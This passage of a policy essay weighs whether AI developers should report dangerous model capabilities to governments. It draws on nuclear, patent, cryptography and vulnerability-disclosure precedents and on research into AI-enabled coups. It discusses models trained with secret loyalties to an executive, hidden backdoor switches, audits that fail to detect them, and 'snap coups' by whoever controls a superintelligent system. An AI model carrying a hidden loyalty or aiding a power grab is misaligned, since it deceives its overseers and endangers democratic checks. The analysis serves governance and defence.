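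Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using previously unknown flaws more often, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft's conclusion rested on less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

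From 2018 to 2020, the emergency team's public database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. In 2022 it listed only ten. This also suggests that the industry ministry was not passing reports to manufacturers, because any flaws it passed on should have reappeared in the database once the manufacturers had repaired them. At least one foreign company that complied with the rule told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports about its own products in return.

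Chinese intelligence would have learned of many security flaws without the 2021 rule. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, and its 151 partner companies must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them first. The 2021 rule added the flaws that companies find in their own products or learn about from outside researchers. The state had previously received these only if somebody volunteered them.

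Among these cases, China's rule is the critics' best evidence that a notification duty can support a state's offensive operations. The rule does not give the state ownership of the companies, and the government benefits from leaving them in business because their researchers keep finding new flaws.

A state can also hoard flaws that nobody reports to it. The NSA had reportedly known about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when, in April 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Within weeks, criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States does have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes that process as generally favouring disclosure.

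### The European Union's rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required similar notice since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers of digital products must report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to give a fuller account and, once a repair or workaround is available, 14 days to submit a final report. They file through a single website, which sends the report to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team is usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions, and it forwards the report to teams in other countries where the product is on sale (Markovic 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

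The EU collects much less than China. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that only they know about, and the 72-hour report only has to describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack. Still, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) acknowledges that in rare cases a report could enable even an unskilled attacker to build a working exploit. The team that receives such a report may wait for a fix before forwarding it.

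Experts warned in a 2023 open letter that intelligence agencies might misuse these reports. EFF, a digital rights group, says 56 people signed it, including specialists from Google and Panasonic. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories predicted that dozens of agencies would gain access to a live database of unrepaired flaws. They asked lawmakers to explicitly ban intelligence, surveillance and offensive uses of the reports, and to require reports only after a repair was public. The European Union did neither in the articles that set up the reporting system, but it required strict security and need-to-know sharing for unrepaired flaws.

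Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that companies took about nine days to repair a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that speed, a spy agency warned after 24 hours would have up to eight days to exploit the flaw, plus whatever time customers took to install the repair. Agencies can do a lot in eight days, but a flaw that criminals are already using has little long-term value because the manufacturer is hurrying to fix it.

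There is no public evidence that a European intelligence agency has used a report made under the Act. This is weak reassurance, because the system is only twelve weeks old and any such use would be secret.

### What made appropriation more likely

The cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | What the state received | Who received it | Could private work continue? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
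| Fission | An idea that cost about $2 billion to turn into a weapon | The president, then a small committee | Hardly at all after 1942 | Built the weapon, then made a monopoly |
| Patent applications | A full description of the invention | The Patent Office, then defence agencies | Yes, with limits under a secrecy order | Silenced about one in 1,700 in 2024 |
| Cryptography papers | A complete method | The NSA | Yes | Objected to two of about 46 |
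| Chinese flaw reports | Much of what a hacker needs | An industry ministry that shares them | Yes, and the state depends on it | Probably used some for spying |
| EU flaw reports | Usually a general description | National response teams and ENISA | Yes | No known intelligence use |

A report is most tempting when officials can use it almost immediately. An intelligence agency can turn a detailed flaw report into an attack within days, and has to hurry because a repair will make the report worthless. Einstein's letter gave Roosevelt nothing he could use without years of work, which helps explain why officials could neglect it for so long. The cryptography papers contained complete methods, but the NSA took very little. It already had good encryption and mainly wanted to stop foreign governments from getting it. It had no power to suppress a paper against the authors' wishes just because they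 had submitted it for review.

The first recipient's purpose matters less than where the information goes next. Chinese law requires the country's industry ministry to share what it learns, even though the ministry is not a spy agency. The British findings went first to Briggs, who worked for a civilian standards bureau, and had little effect until Oliphant took them to more ambitious people. Anthropic briefed CISA about Mythos, but the NSA had the model weeks earlier.

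War made governments much more willing to act on what they were told. It turned fission from a scientific curiosity into the subject of a race with Germany, and it led to many more secrecy orders on patents. But rivalry between states may be enough to make governments act. China introduced its rule in peacetime, and new American secrecy orders rose eightfold between 2020 and 2024 without a declared war.

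The cryptographers' best protection was that they could work without depending on the NSA. They had university jobs, a second funder and a right to publish, so the NSA had to bargain with them. The nuclear physicists were less independent because they needed uranium, graphite and eventually whole factories, which only a government would pay for in wartime.

These lessons are tentative. Fission was developed in wartime, at enormous cost and under military control, so nobody can tell which of these factors mattered most. As with the 2026 cases, the record probably also leaves out notices that changed nothing.

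AI fits none of these precedents exactly. A report that Quill can break into hospital networks doesn't enable an official to do so, so it is less dangerous than a flaw report. But unlike the bomb in 1939, Quill already exists. A government that wants Quill doesn't have to spend three years and $2 billion building it, because an engineer can copy the weights in hours. The remaining obstacles are the developer's consent, the law and the developer's security.

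Some reports about AI would give officials a capability they could use. If Quill's developer attached a list of flaws the model had found, the report would also be a flaw report, and the Chinese experience would apply directly. The same is true of instructions that reliably get around Quill's safeguards, if officials can already use the model.

AI developers are more independent than the physicists of 1939 because they have paying customers and their own data centres. But they are easier to pressure than the cryptographers were. A cryptographer could end an argument over a disputed proof by sending it to a journal, while a developer that wants to keep selling Quill has to stay on good terms with officials who can block its release.

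## Whether state control concentrates power more than private control

A developer that needs officials' goodwill to sell its models will find it hard to resist those officials. This affects the critics' fifth premise, that telling the government leaves things worse than silence would. Whether that premise is true depends largely on whether a model like Quill is most dangerous in the hands of the firm that built it, the state, or the two acting together.

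The danger is power concentration, where a small group gains so much control over a society that others can no longer check or reverse it. Great wealth or a large army isn't enough for that as long as voters, judges, rivals and the group's own staff can still stop the group.

### The checks on a firm and on a state

| Check | On a firm's leaders | On a head of government | Once AI does most of the work |
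|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | They have none, unless they build it or corrupt systems that an army buys | The leader already commands it, within the law | Few soldiers remain who could refuse an order |
| Elections | The public has no vote; shareholders may | Voters can replace the leader | Strikes lose their force, so cancelling an election costs less |
| Courts | Judges can fine a firm or break it up | Judges rely partly on the executive to carry out rulings against it | Fewer officials remain who would side with a judge |
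| Competitors | Rival firms can take customers and staff | None at home; other states abroad | A large technical lead could leave either without rivals |
| Staff | Can refuse, leak or join a rival | Can refuse, leak or resign | A plan needs far fewer people |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements | Classification, with prison for leakers | Fewer people know anything worth leaking |
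| Reversing a mistake | A lawsuit, a regulator or bankruptcy | An election, impeachment or a revolt | Depends on who controls the AI |

The biggest difference is who controls armed force. A company that wanted to rule a country would have to overcome the army, whereas a president who wanted to rule without limits would already command it. Today a government can stop a company that misbehaves, if necessary by arresting its executives, and no company has that power over a government.

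Elections give the public more control over the state than over AI companies. Americans can vote out a president but have no say in who runs OpenAI, and at Anthropic the founders' special shares would leave even most investors with little say. Courts, however, are a weaker check on the president than on a company. The government enforces rulings against companies, but the US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, belong to the Justice Department, so a ruling against the president works only if the president's own officials obey it.

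History also suggests that states are the greater danger. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how control of AI could undermine civilian government, cites research showing that democracies now decay more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. However, no company in the historical record had anything like Quill, so the record may understate the danger from firms.

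Mistakes are hard to reverse under both state and private control. A new president can undo a predecessor's decisions, but powers that a government takes in an emergency often outlast the emergency. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, therefore recommends laws under which emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set time.

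### What happens when nobody has to obey

Most of the checks in the table depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. She said that launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country currently requires a great many willing people, and that she expects AI to remove that requirement.

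Replacing people with AI could make a plot much less likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If AI does all but 20 of the jobs, that chance rises to 82%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the true change would be smaller.

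Both firms and states would lose this protection, but the loss would be greater for states because they rely on more people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel, while a frontier developer has a few thousand employees. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even dictators have needed supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, but they would no longer need them if AI could do that work.

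In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave two examples of such refusals in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. East German border guards did not shoot the crowds crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Patel fears that governments will replace such people with AI that never questions an order.

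Staff shortages also limit surveillance, because no agency has enough people to watch every camera. Patel estimates that AI could watch them all for about $30 billion a year, assuming 100 million cameras in the United States, one image from each every ten seconds, and a cost of one cent per hundred images. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, as he expects, the cost would drop to $300 million two years later without any new law or vote.

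Elections would weaken more slowly. Hadshar points out that cancelling an election is difficult now because the public could strike or rebel. If AI did nearly all the work and most of the fighting, neither threat would matter much, and a government funded by revenue from AI companies could neglect its citizens as some oil-rich autocracies do. She doesn't think a cancelled election is the most likely outcome, and in the interview highlights published by Qureshi, she describes a country that still votes while a small group of oligarchs makes the important decisions.

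AI models could in theory refuse orders in people's place. Patel wants them to have a robust sense of right and wrong, though he admits that what one person calls virtue another may call misalignment. That sense is also easier to remove from a model than from a soldier, because whoever controls the training can remove it from every copy at once.

### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

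| Route | How it works | Who could use it | Whether it needs a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Leaders replace staff with AI that obeys them alone | Heads of state and military commanders | Yes, because the plotters must already hold office |
| Secret loyalty | AI passes security tests but serves a hidden master | Leaders of an AI project | Usually as a customer that puts the AI in charge of something important |
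| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best AI for themselves | Leaders of an AI project or senior officials | No, but government powers make it much easier |

Exclusive access to the best models matters because they may be far better than other models at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. People with that access could build up power for some time before doing anything openly illegal.

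These advantages could lead to a military coup, to an elected leader gradually removing the limits on their power, or to a group building its own armed force. Only the last would let a company bypass the state's forces. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company could probably do this only after an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one developer gets far ahead of the others. A head of state who fills the army with personally loyal AI doesn't need any developer to be ahead, because several competing firms could supply the AI.

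A coup by the state therefore depends on fewer unlikely events than one by a company's private army. But secret loyalty doesn't require a huge technical lead either, provided that an army or a ministry buys the model. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions that a single engineer or an outsider's cyberattack could also plant a hidden back door in a powerful system.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely, and notification is one form of that oversight. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

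Hadshar has since warned that government oversight of labs may make a company coup less likely but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits could have the same effect. A well-meaning company might hide a switch in its models that disables them if a government tries to use them to seize power, and an audit that finds secret loyalties would also find the switch.

The hidden switch is a poor safeguard, though, because the chief executive could also use it for a coup. Patel asks readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink satellite service in any war that Congress had not authorized. He thinks the condition sounds reasonable but no military could accept it. A limit the company publishes is better because the customer and the public can both judge it. However, Anthropic's experience shows that a government may punish a company for that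 too.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson also wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), so its conclusions are not independent of the work on coups. It compares a single centralized project with several competing ones on racing, security and power, and concludes that centralization is probably harmful because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson call this a best guess and say that no one should be very confident that centralization would be good.

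A single Western project would end the race among Western developers, which might leave more time for safety. But regulation could also slow a race, and competitors have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, and Congress might not allow a project meant to beat China to pause.

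A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better government help with security. But it would also be a more valuable target, which could provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought concludes that centralization would probably stop less capable attackers from stealing the model weights, but might not stop China.

The arguments about power more clearly favor competing projects over a single one. Experts at one project could recognize and expose wrongdoing at another, but a single project would leave few such experts outside it. Competitors also have to sell good models to stay in business, so the public gets access to something close to the best AI, while a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. A single project would also work more closely with the White House, partly because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects.

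Good rules could reduce these problems. For example, a single project could license many companies to adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar the project from lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project became powerful. If a state project stopped serving the public, it would break a policy but wouldn't lose its customers as a company would.

The conclusion assumes that the government can protect several projects from theft, and that the risk of AI itself seizing power is fairly low, which the paper puts at under 10%. Many people would dispute both assumptions. Every additional project increases the chance that someone builds a system nobody can control. If each project had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five would is nearly 10%. Someone who thought each project's chance was 10% would get 41% for five, and might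 reasonably prefer one project despite the risk of dictatorship.

Forethought also rejects the claim that one project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for instance, the market has room for at least two developers. One firm could still pull far ahead by automating its own research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap public access to models nearly as good as the best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the best models' effective computing power.

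These suggestions weaken the critics' fifth premise, because overseeing a leading firm requires information about it. If nobody outside Quill's developer knows that it has automated its research, nobody can stop it from becoming a monopoly. Staying silent could therefore lead to the single project that critics of notification want to avoid, but run by a chief executive instead of a president.

### Elected governments, free markets and the merger of the two

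Thompson argues that executives have no right to decide how a decisive technology is used when a country has an elected government. This is a strong argument for laws that Congress passes, but a weaker one for the demands of a defence secretary. Gruber, who otherwise has some sympathy for Thompson's view, noted that Congress played no part in the dispute with Anthropic.

Patel accepts that letting private companies develop superintelligence is crazy but sees no reason to think the government would do better. He compares AI to industrialization, which produced chemical weapons and bombers without giving governments a right to requisition every factory. Governments banned or regulated particular weapons, and he would treat AI the same way. But if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would not want it to be private. He and Thompson therefore disagree mostly about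 how many companies will be able to build such systems.

Even so, Patel distrusts regulation because a government can define terms such as "autonomy risk" however it wants. An official could call a model dangerously autonomous because it refuses to help with mass surveillance. Under a bad government, a duty to notify officials about dangerously autonomous models could become a duty to report models that refuse their orders.

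Adam Thierer makes a broader case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in AI would choose winners and protect them. In the 1970s, the economist Alfred Kahn became head of the agency that set American air fares and routes, and found it so devoted to the airlines' interests that he helped abolish it.

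Thierer also gives recent examples. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer expects officials with similar influence over AI companies to use it to shape the models' answers, which would affect far more people than a television licence does.

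These examples support Thierer's claim that officials will use whatever influence they have. They don't show that a report gives officials that influence, since the government had a formal stake in one case and licensing power in the other. His worries about innovation matter less here than his worries about speech. A state that slowed AI down would do economic harm, but it might also give judges and legislators more time to keep up.

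Sacks thinks the state and the companies will stop being separate. In June 2026 he warned conservatives about "Central Government AI", which would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". Lichtenberg reports that Sacks saw no victory in beating China if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and co-founded an investment firm with holdings in the arms maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit. He therefore has a financial reason to oppose public ownership, but he also knows how closely government and industry are connected.

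Noahpinion describes the Anthropic dispute as a fundamental conflict between the nation-state and the corporation. If the two merged, that conflict would disappear, along with much of the protection it gives everyone else. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that AI companies and populist politicians are already moving closer together because both dislike institutional limits. The Cairo Review describes a similar movement in how companies handle their most capable models, since trusted customers, monitoring and coordination with the government are becoming a normal part of a release.

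The events of 2026 fit Sacks's warning better than they fit a simple state takeover. Anthropic has engineers inside the NSA and has promised the government computing power, and OpenAI has offered it shares. But a firm and a state can work together without merging in the sense that matters here, which is that neither would expose the other's abuses. Anthropic, for example, took the Pentagon to court while the NSA was using its model.

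### Three things that "moving the risk" can mean

People who say that notification only moves the risk from firms to states may have any of three outcomes in mind. The table gives invented probabilities that someone seizes lasting power, with and without notification.

| Outcome | Executives alone | Officials alone | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 6% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
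| Risk passes to the state | 2% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
| Risk is shared | 4% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| Risk falls | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

When the risk passes to the state, officials learn enough to control the company, and the company can no longer resist them. The total risk stays the same, so whether someone favors notifying the government will depend on whom they would rather have in charge. Hadshar says people disagree sharply about whether they would prefer the US government or Google as dictator of the world. Some think Google would be more competent, while others point out that governments have to represent people and face stronger checks.

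When the risk is shared, executives and officials can help each other. The company gets contracts and protection from rivals, and the officials get a model that does what they want. This is the worst case in the table because executives and officials would otherwise be the people most likely to expose each other.

The risk falls if officials learn what the company can do, the company learns what officials have asked for, and both remain free to speak. Circumstances determine which of the three outcomes follows, as three thought experiments show.

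### A model loyal to its chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of Quill's developer has a few engineers train the model to secretly serve the chief executive. Quill behaves normally for everyone else, so hospitals, ministries and the army all buy it. When the chief executive gives the order, Quill will let the plotters into these customers' systems.

A written report to the government would probably not mention the loyalty, because the chief executive approves it. More people would still have to lie, though, and one of them might reveal the loyalty. An incident report would come too late, if it came at all.

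Early access lets officials inspect a model, but they might miss a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built narrow secret loyalties into test models and tried five kinds of audit that rely on what a model writes; the loyalties could escape detection. The examples that created them made up about 3% to 12.5% of the training data, so inspectors who could examine that data would at least have something to find.

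Competition would help less than Thierer might hope. Forethought expects experts at rival firms to help expose secret loyalties, but a rival without Quill's weights can only ask the model questions, as any customer can. The government is better placed to demand the training records, and it has a strong reason to look for secret loyalties because it would be a likely victim of them.

This is the best case for notification, because the officials' self-interest conflicts with the chief executive's. The risk falls if officials find Quill's loyalty to the chief executive and have it removed, but if they ask the engineers to make Quill loyal to the president instead, the state becomes the source of the risk.

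### A state project under a leader who ignores the courts

In the second case, the government has merged the leading developers into one project, which builds Quill's successor. The president orders engineers to make the model obey only the president's office and deploys it in the army and the police. A judge forbids this, and the president ignores the ruling.

Notification now does almost nothing, because the engineers report the model's capabilities to the person who is misusing it. The companies' earlier reports may have helped cause the merger by convincing officials that AI was too powerful to leave in private hands. If the government would have created the project anyway, as Aschenbrenner expected, those reports affected only when it did so.

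Telling people outside the executive branch could make a difference. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have access to the best AI too. In Belfield's allied partnership, foreign governments would also know what the project was doing and could threaten to leave. Any of them would need to hear about the order while the army and police still had enough people who could refuse it. Once the model has replaced those people, Congress could have nobody to send to stop the order, even if it knew everything.

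The president could also lose power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows the existing political or military authorities. That person could be the head of the project or someone with access to its training. A state project gives power to the people who run the system, and voters may never have heard of them.

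Thompson's argument fails in this case because a president who ignores the courts has lost much of the democratic claim to decide. Thierer's warning is right, because no rival developer is left for anyone to turn to. But premise 5 holds only if the companies' reports caused the merger or helped the president afterwards.

### Several firms and one customer

In the last case, five competing developers have models about as good as Quill. The president wants AI to read the private messages of political opponents, and asks each developer in turn.

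Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of refusing a government's request, whatever the others do. With one developer, there is a 20% chance that it agrees. With five, the chance that at least one agrees is 67%. Competition protects customers from a bad company, but it also helps a bad government find a willing supplier. The Pentagon similarly moved its work to competitors when Anthropic kept its two restrictions.

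The number of suppliers may eventually stop mattering. Patel predicts that within 12 months of a frontier model's release, many other developers will be able to build one as good. He also predicts that the government could use a free open model for simple surveillance. He concludes that only laws and norms against government misuse can solve the problem, not corporate courage. Hadshar blames such a case on both the decline of democratic limits inside the government and the companies' inability to agree on what they will all refuse.

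Using several suppliers still protects the state from any one of them. If the army uses five firms' models, one disloyal chief executive can't take control of everything. Countries have long divided their armed forces in a similar way to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing AI systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Here the president can give orders to all five models, so dividing them offers little protection against a president who wants to seize power.

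Confidential notification makes the president's search easier. Each developer knows its own model well, but the government has reports on all five and can see which is most capable and which refuses least. The supplier that agrees then has reason to keep the arrangement secret and protect its contract, so the firm and the state share the risk.

The other four developers know what the president asked for. If one of them told Congress or a newspaper while elections and courts still worked, the risk could fall. They turned the work down, so they have no contract to lose by speaking. But they may keep quiet if they need the government's permission to release their next models.

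## Reporting rules that limit what a government may do with what it learns

A company that fears losing control of a model to the government has reason to report it late, vaguely or not at all. Quill's developer could wait until launch day, write "strong cybersecurity performance" instead of giving the success rate against hospital networks, or skip the hospital test so that it has no result to report. This can happen even if seizures are rare. To use invented numbers, if officials took a model after one notice in fifty, and the news led ten other developers to write notices too vague to act on, the government would lose ten warnings in exchange for one model.

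Even a government that doesn't want to seize anything benefits from legal limits on how it may use what it learns, because developers who can't be sure of its intentions can still read the law.

### Evidence from the oil industry

Economists have studied this fear in the oil industry, where high prices make it obvious that there are profits to take. *The Resource Curse* (Durnev and Guriev, 2008) models a company that has just learned how much profit it will make. If the company publishes the figure, investors pay a fair price for its shares. But the government also sees the figure, and it takes a larger share of larger profits. If the reported profit doubles, the share taken doubles too, so the company loses four times as much money. More companies hide their profits when the government can easily take them, and fewer do when they badly need outside investors.

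Durnev and Guriev tested this with data on almost 30,000 companies in 72 industries and 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. They could not observe hidden profits, so they inferred secrecy from three signs: reported earnings that fit poorly with a company's sales and assets, trading patterns that suggest insiders know more than other investors, and a share price that just follows the market. They then checked whether secrecy was greatest in industries whose value rose with the oil price, when that price was high and the government had a record of corruption and weak property rights.

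The study found that companies at risk of expropriation are less transparent where property rights are insecure. The result for its combined measure of secrecy is only moderately strong, since chance would produce a result like it about 9% of the time if there were no real effect. The three signs of secrecy gave clearer results separately. A later version of the study, *Resource Curse*, covers more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries and finds the same pattern.

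Durnev and Guriev's main example is Yukos, a Russian oil company. After its owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, disclosed his stake and invited foreigners onto the board, its market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The government then seized the company and imprisoned him. His political ambitions were probably part of the reason, but investors concluded that openness was dangerous, and shares in Russia's more transparent companies fell the most.

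*Voluntary Self Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* reports a similar reaction to compulsory disclosure of what oil and gas companies pay foreign governments. The average company's shares fell about 1% relative to the market. The fall was 2.4% to 3.8% for companies working in countries that prohibit such disclosure and have a high risk of expropriation. The prohibitions may explain part of that difference, because a company cannot obey both sets of rules.

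These findings apply only partly to American AI developers. Durnev and Guriev left the United States out of their tests because they had used American data to measure each industry's dependence on oil. American property rights are also stronger than those in the countries where the effect was largest. Durnev and Guriev assume that high-technology companies are hard to expropriate because their value lies in their employees' skills. This is less true of AI, since a copy of Quill works without the people who built it.

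Their model also suggests that developers are likely to hide AI systems they use only in-house and abilities that interest intelligence agencies more than customers. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous sums from investors, so they have good reason to advertise what their products can do, but they have less reason to advertise these systems and abilities.

Some evidence from American cybersecurity also suggests that companies share less when the law stops protecting them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of hacking with the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until 12 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. Two weeks after the law expired, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved*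 (2025) reported that companies were sharing more slowly because they now consulted lawyers first. Two security firms, CrowdStrike and Halcyon, promised to carry on as before. This evidence is weak because it comes from industry sources who gave no figures, and some of them wanted the law renewed. The companies were also worried about lawsuits, not seizure.

### Report facts and keep the weights

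A notice should describe Quill without enabling anyone to run it. The developer would report success rates, safeguards and the number of users, and send the list of flaws to the software makers who can fix them. Officials who wanted the model itself would have to ask for it, order the developer to hand it over, or steal it.

This rule's weakness is that officials must trust the developer's figures. They could check the figures by testing Quill on the developer's own computers, where the developer can log every request. Current practice is looser. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give its testers versions with reduced safeguards and allow tests in classified settings. Testers need such versions to see the worst a model can do, but a hacking agency would want them too. S.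 2938 goes further by requiring developers to provide model weights on request to a programme that would also draft options for nationalization.

### Separate the testers from the users

The officials who judge whether Quill is safe should not work for an agency that wants to use it. Such an agency gains from a long test because only it, and not the public, has the model during that time. It may also prefer that nobody fixes the flaws it finds.

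The June order does little to separate the two jobs, because the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that the order gives the NSA and the Treasury central roles in oversight. Congress was more careful in its 2015 law, under which companies send their cybersecurity reports to the Department of Homeland Security. The president may open a second channel at another agency only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, and may never open one at the Department of Defense or the NSA.

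However, the same law requires Homeland Security to pass the reports on automatically to several departments, including Defense, which the NSA is part of. The NSA can therefore receive the reports even though it cannot collect them itself, much as Chinese intelligence can receive flaw reports that companies send to an industry ministry. A rule that limits who receives a notice also has to limit who it can be passed on to.

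Separation also has a drawback, since many of the government employees best able to evaluate a hacking model work at the NSA. The NSA could lend some of them to CAISI, on condition that they do no offensive work for a year or two afterwards.

### Ban other uses

The 2015 Act also lets federal agencies use what companies share "solely" for purposes listed in title 6, section 1504 of the U.S. Code. These include protecting computer systems, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting crimes such as espionage and identity theft. The law requires a way to audit compliance and penalties for officials who knowingly break the rules.

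The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the provision overly permissive because it allows uses that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A hacking agency could also argue that breaking into a terrorist group's computers prevents a specific threat of death. An AI law could let officials use a notice only to assess Quill's safety, warn people at risk and enforce safety rules. It should also expressly forbid them to use a notice for hacking, ordering the model or planning a takeover.

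The 2015 Act generally bars officials from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. This rule would not suit AI, because an overseer who learned that Quill was unsafe would have to ignore that fact. PolicyRisk summarizes a similar limit in a separate law on compulsory reports of cyber incidents. Officials generally may not regulate or punish a company based on information they obtained only from its report. They must also remove the company's name before sharing the report with the owners of critical infrastructure, but with only half a dozen frontier developers, that would do little to hide the company's identity.

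Officials cannot forget what they have read. An agency that learns about Quill from a notice could look for a second source, such as a talkative employee, and then claim to have relied on that source. In criminal law, prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity and later charge that witness must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source, as the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). A notification law could require the same proof from any agency that orders Quill within two years of receiving a notice about it.

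Census law is stricter. The Census Bureau may use a person's or company's answers only for statistics, and an employee who discloses them faces up to five years in prison. But in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a company's own file copies of its census forms. Congress protected those copies the next year. Without a similar rule for AI, an agency barred from reading Quill's notice could order the developer to hand over its own copy.

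### Tell Congress as well

If only the executive branch receives notices, legislators have to rely for information on the officials they are supposed to check. A congressional committee that received Quill's notice on the same day as the executive branch could ask officials about their plans for the model before they acted on them.

Secrecy can make such a briefing nearly useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about a warrantless surveillance programme. In July 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president that he could not properly assess the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. The public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later. Committees that receive AI notices would need technical staff with security clearances and permission to publish at least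 a summary. More readers also make leaks more likely, which is another reason to leave descriptions of flaws out of the notice.

### Reasons, a deadline and a judge

A law could give officials 30 days from Quill's notice to object to its release. After that, the developer could release the model unless the officials had published their reasons and persuaded a judge to extend the ban. The Supreme Court required a similar procedure for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), under which a board that wanted to stop a film had to go to court promptly and prove its case. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, but Congress could adopt the procedure either way.

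The government followed no such procedure when it restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic then called for a statutory process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, seems to know which standards a developer must meet before releasing a model as capable as Mythos. If officials published their reasons whenever they stopped a model, such standards would gradually develop, because each developer could see why the last model was stopped.

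Judges would be a modest safeguard because they often defer to the executive on national security. Published reasons might help attackers, so the judge would need to see a fuller version than the public does. The law would also have to cover export controls. Otherwise, officials could avoid the judge by sending another letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

### Fix the price in advance

A developer may have to sue for years to get the compensation that the Constitution requires. Congress could set the amount in advance. For example, if officials unlawfully delayed Quill's release, the law could require the agency to pay the developer its lost profit for each day after the deadline. If that profit were $20 million a day, the agency would owe $600 million for a 30-day delay.

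Compensation for a secret copy is harder to set. An agency that runs its own copy of Quill takes no customers from the developer, so the lost profit may be close to zero, and the law would need a fixed fee. Officials who take a model also may not bear the cost, because a central Treasury fund pays most court awards against the government. If the money had to come from their own agency's budget, they would probably have to ask Congress for more, and Congress would find out what they had done.

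A fixed price can also encourage a takeover. If Congress sets it too low, officials can buy any model cheaply, and if it is too high, a failing developer may try to provoke the government into buying its model.

### What the June order promises

Under the White House order, the government's access to covered models will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Including use matters because a confidentiality rule alone would let the NSA hack with Quill as long as it disclosed nothing.

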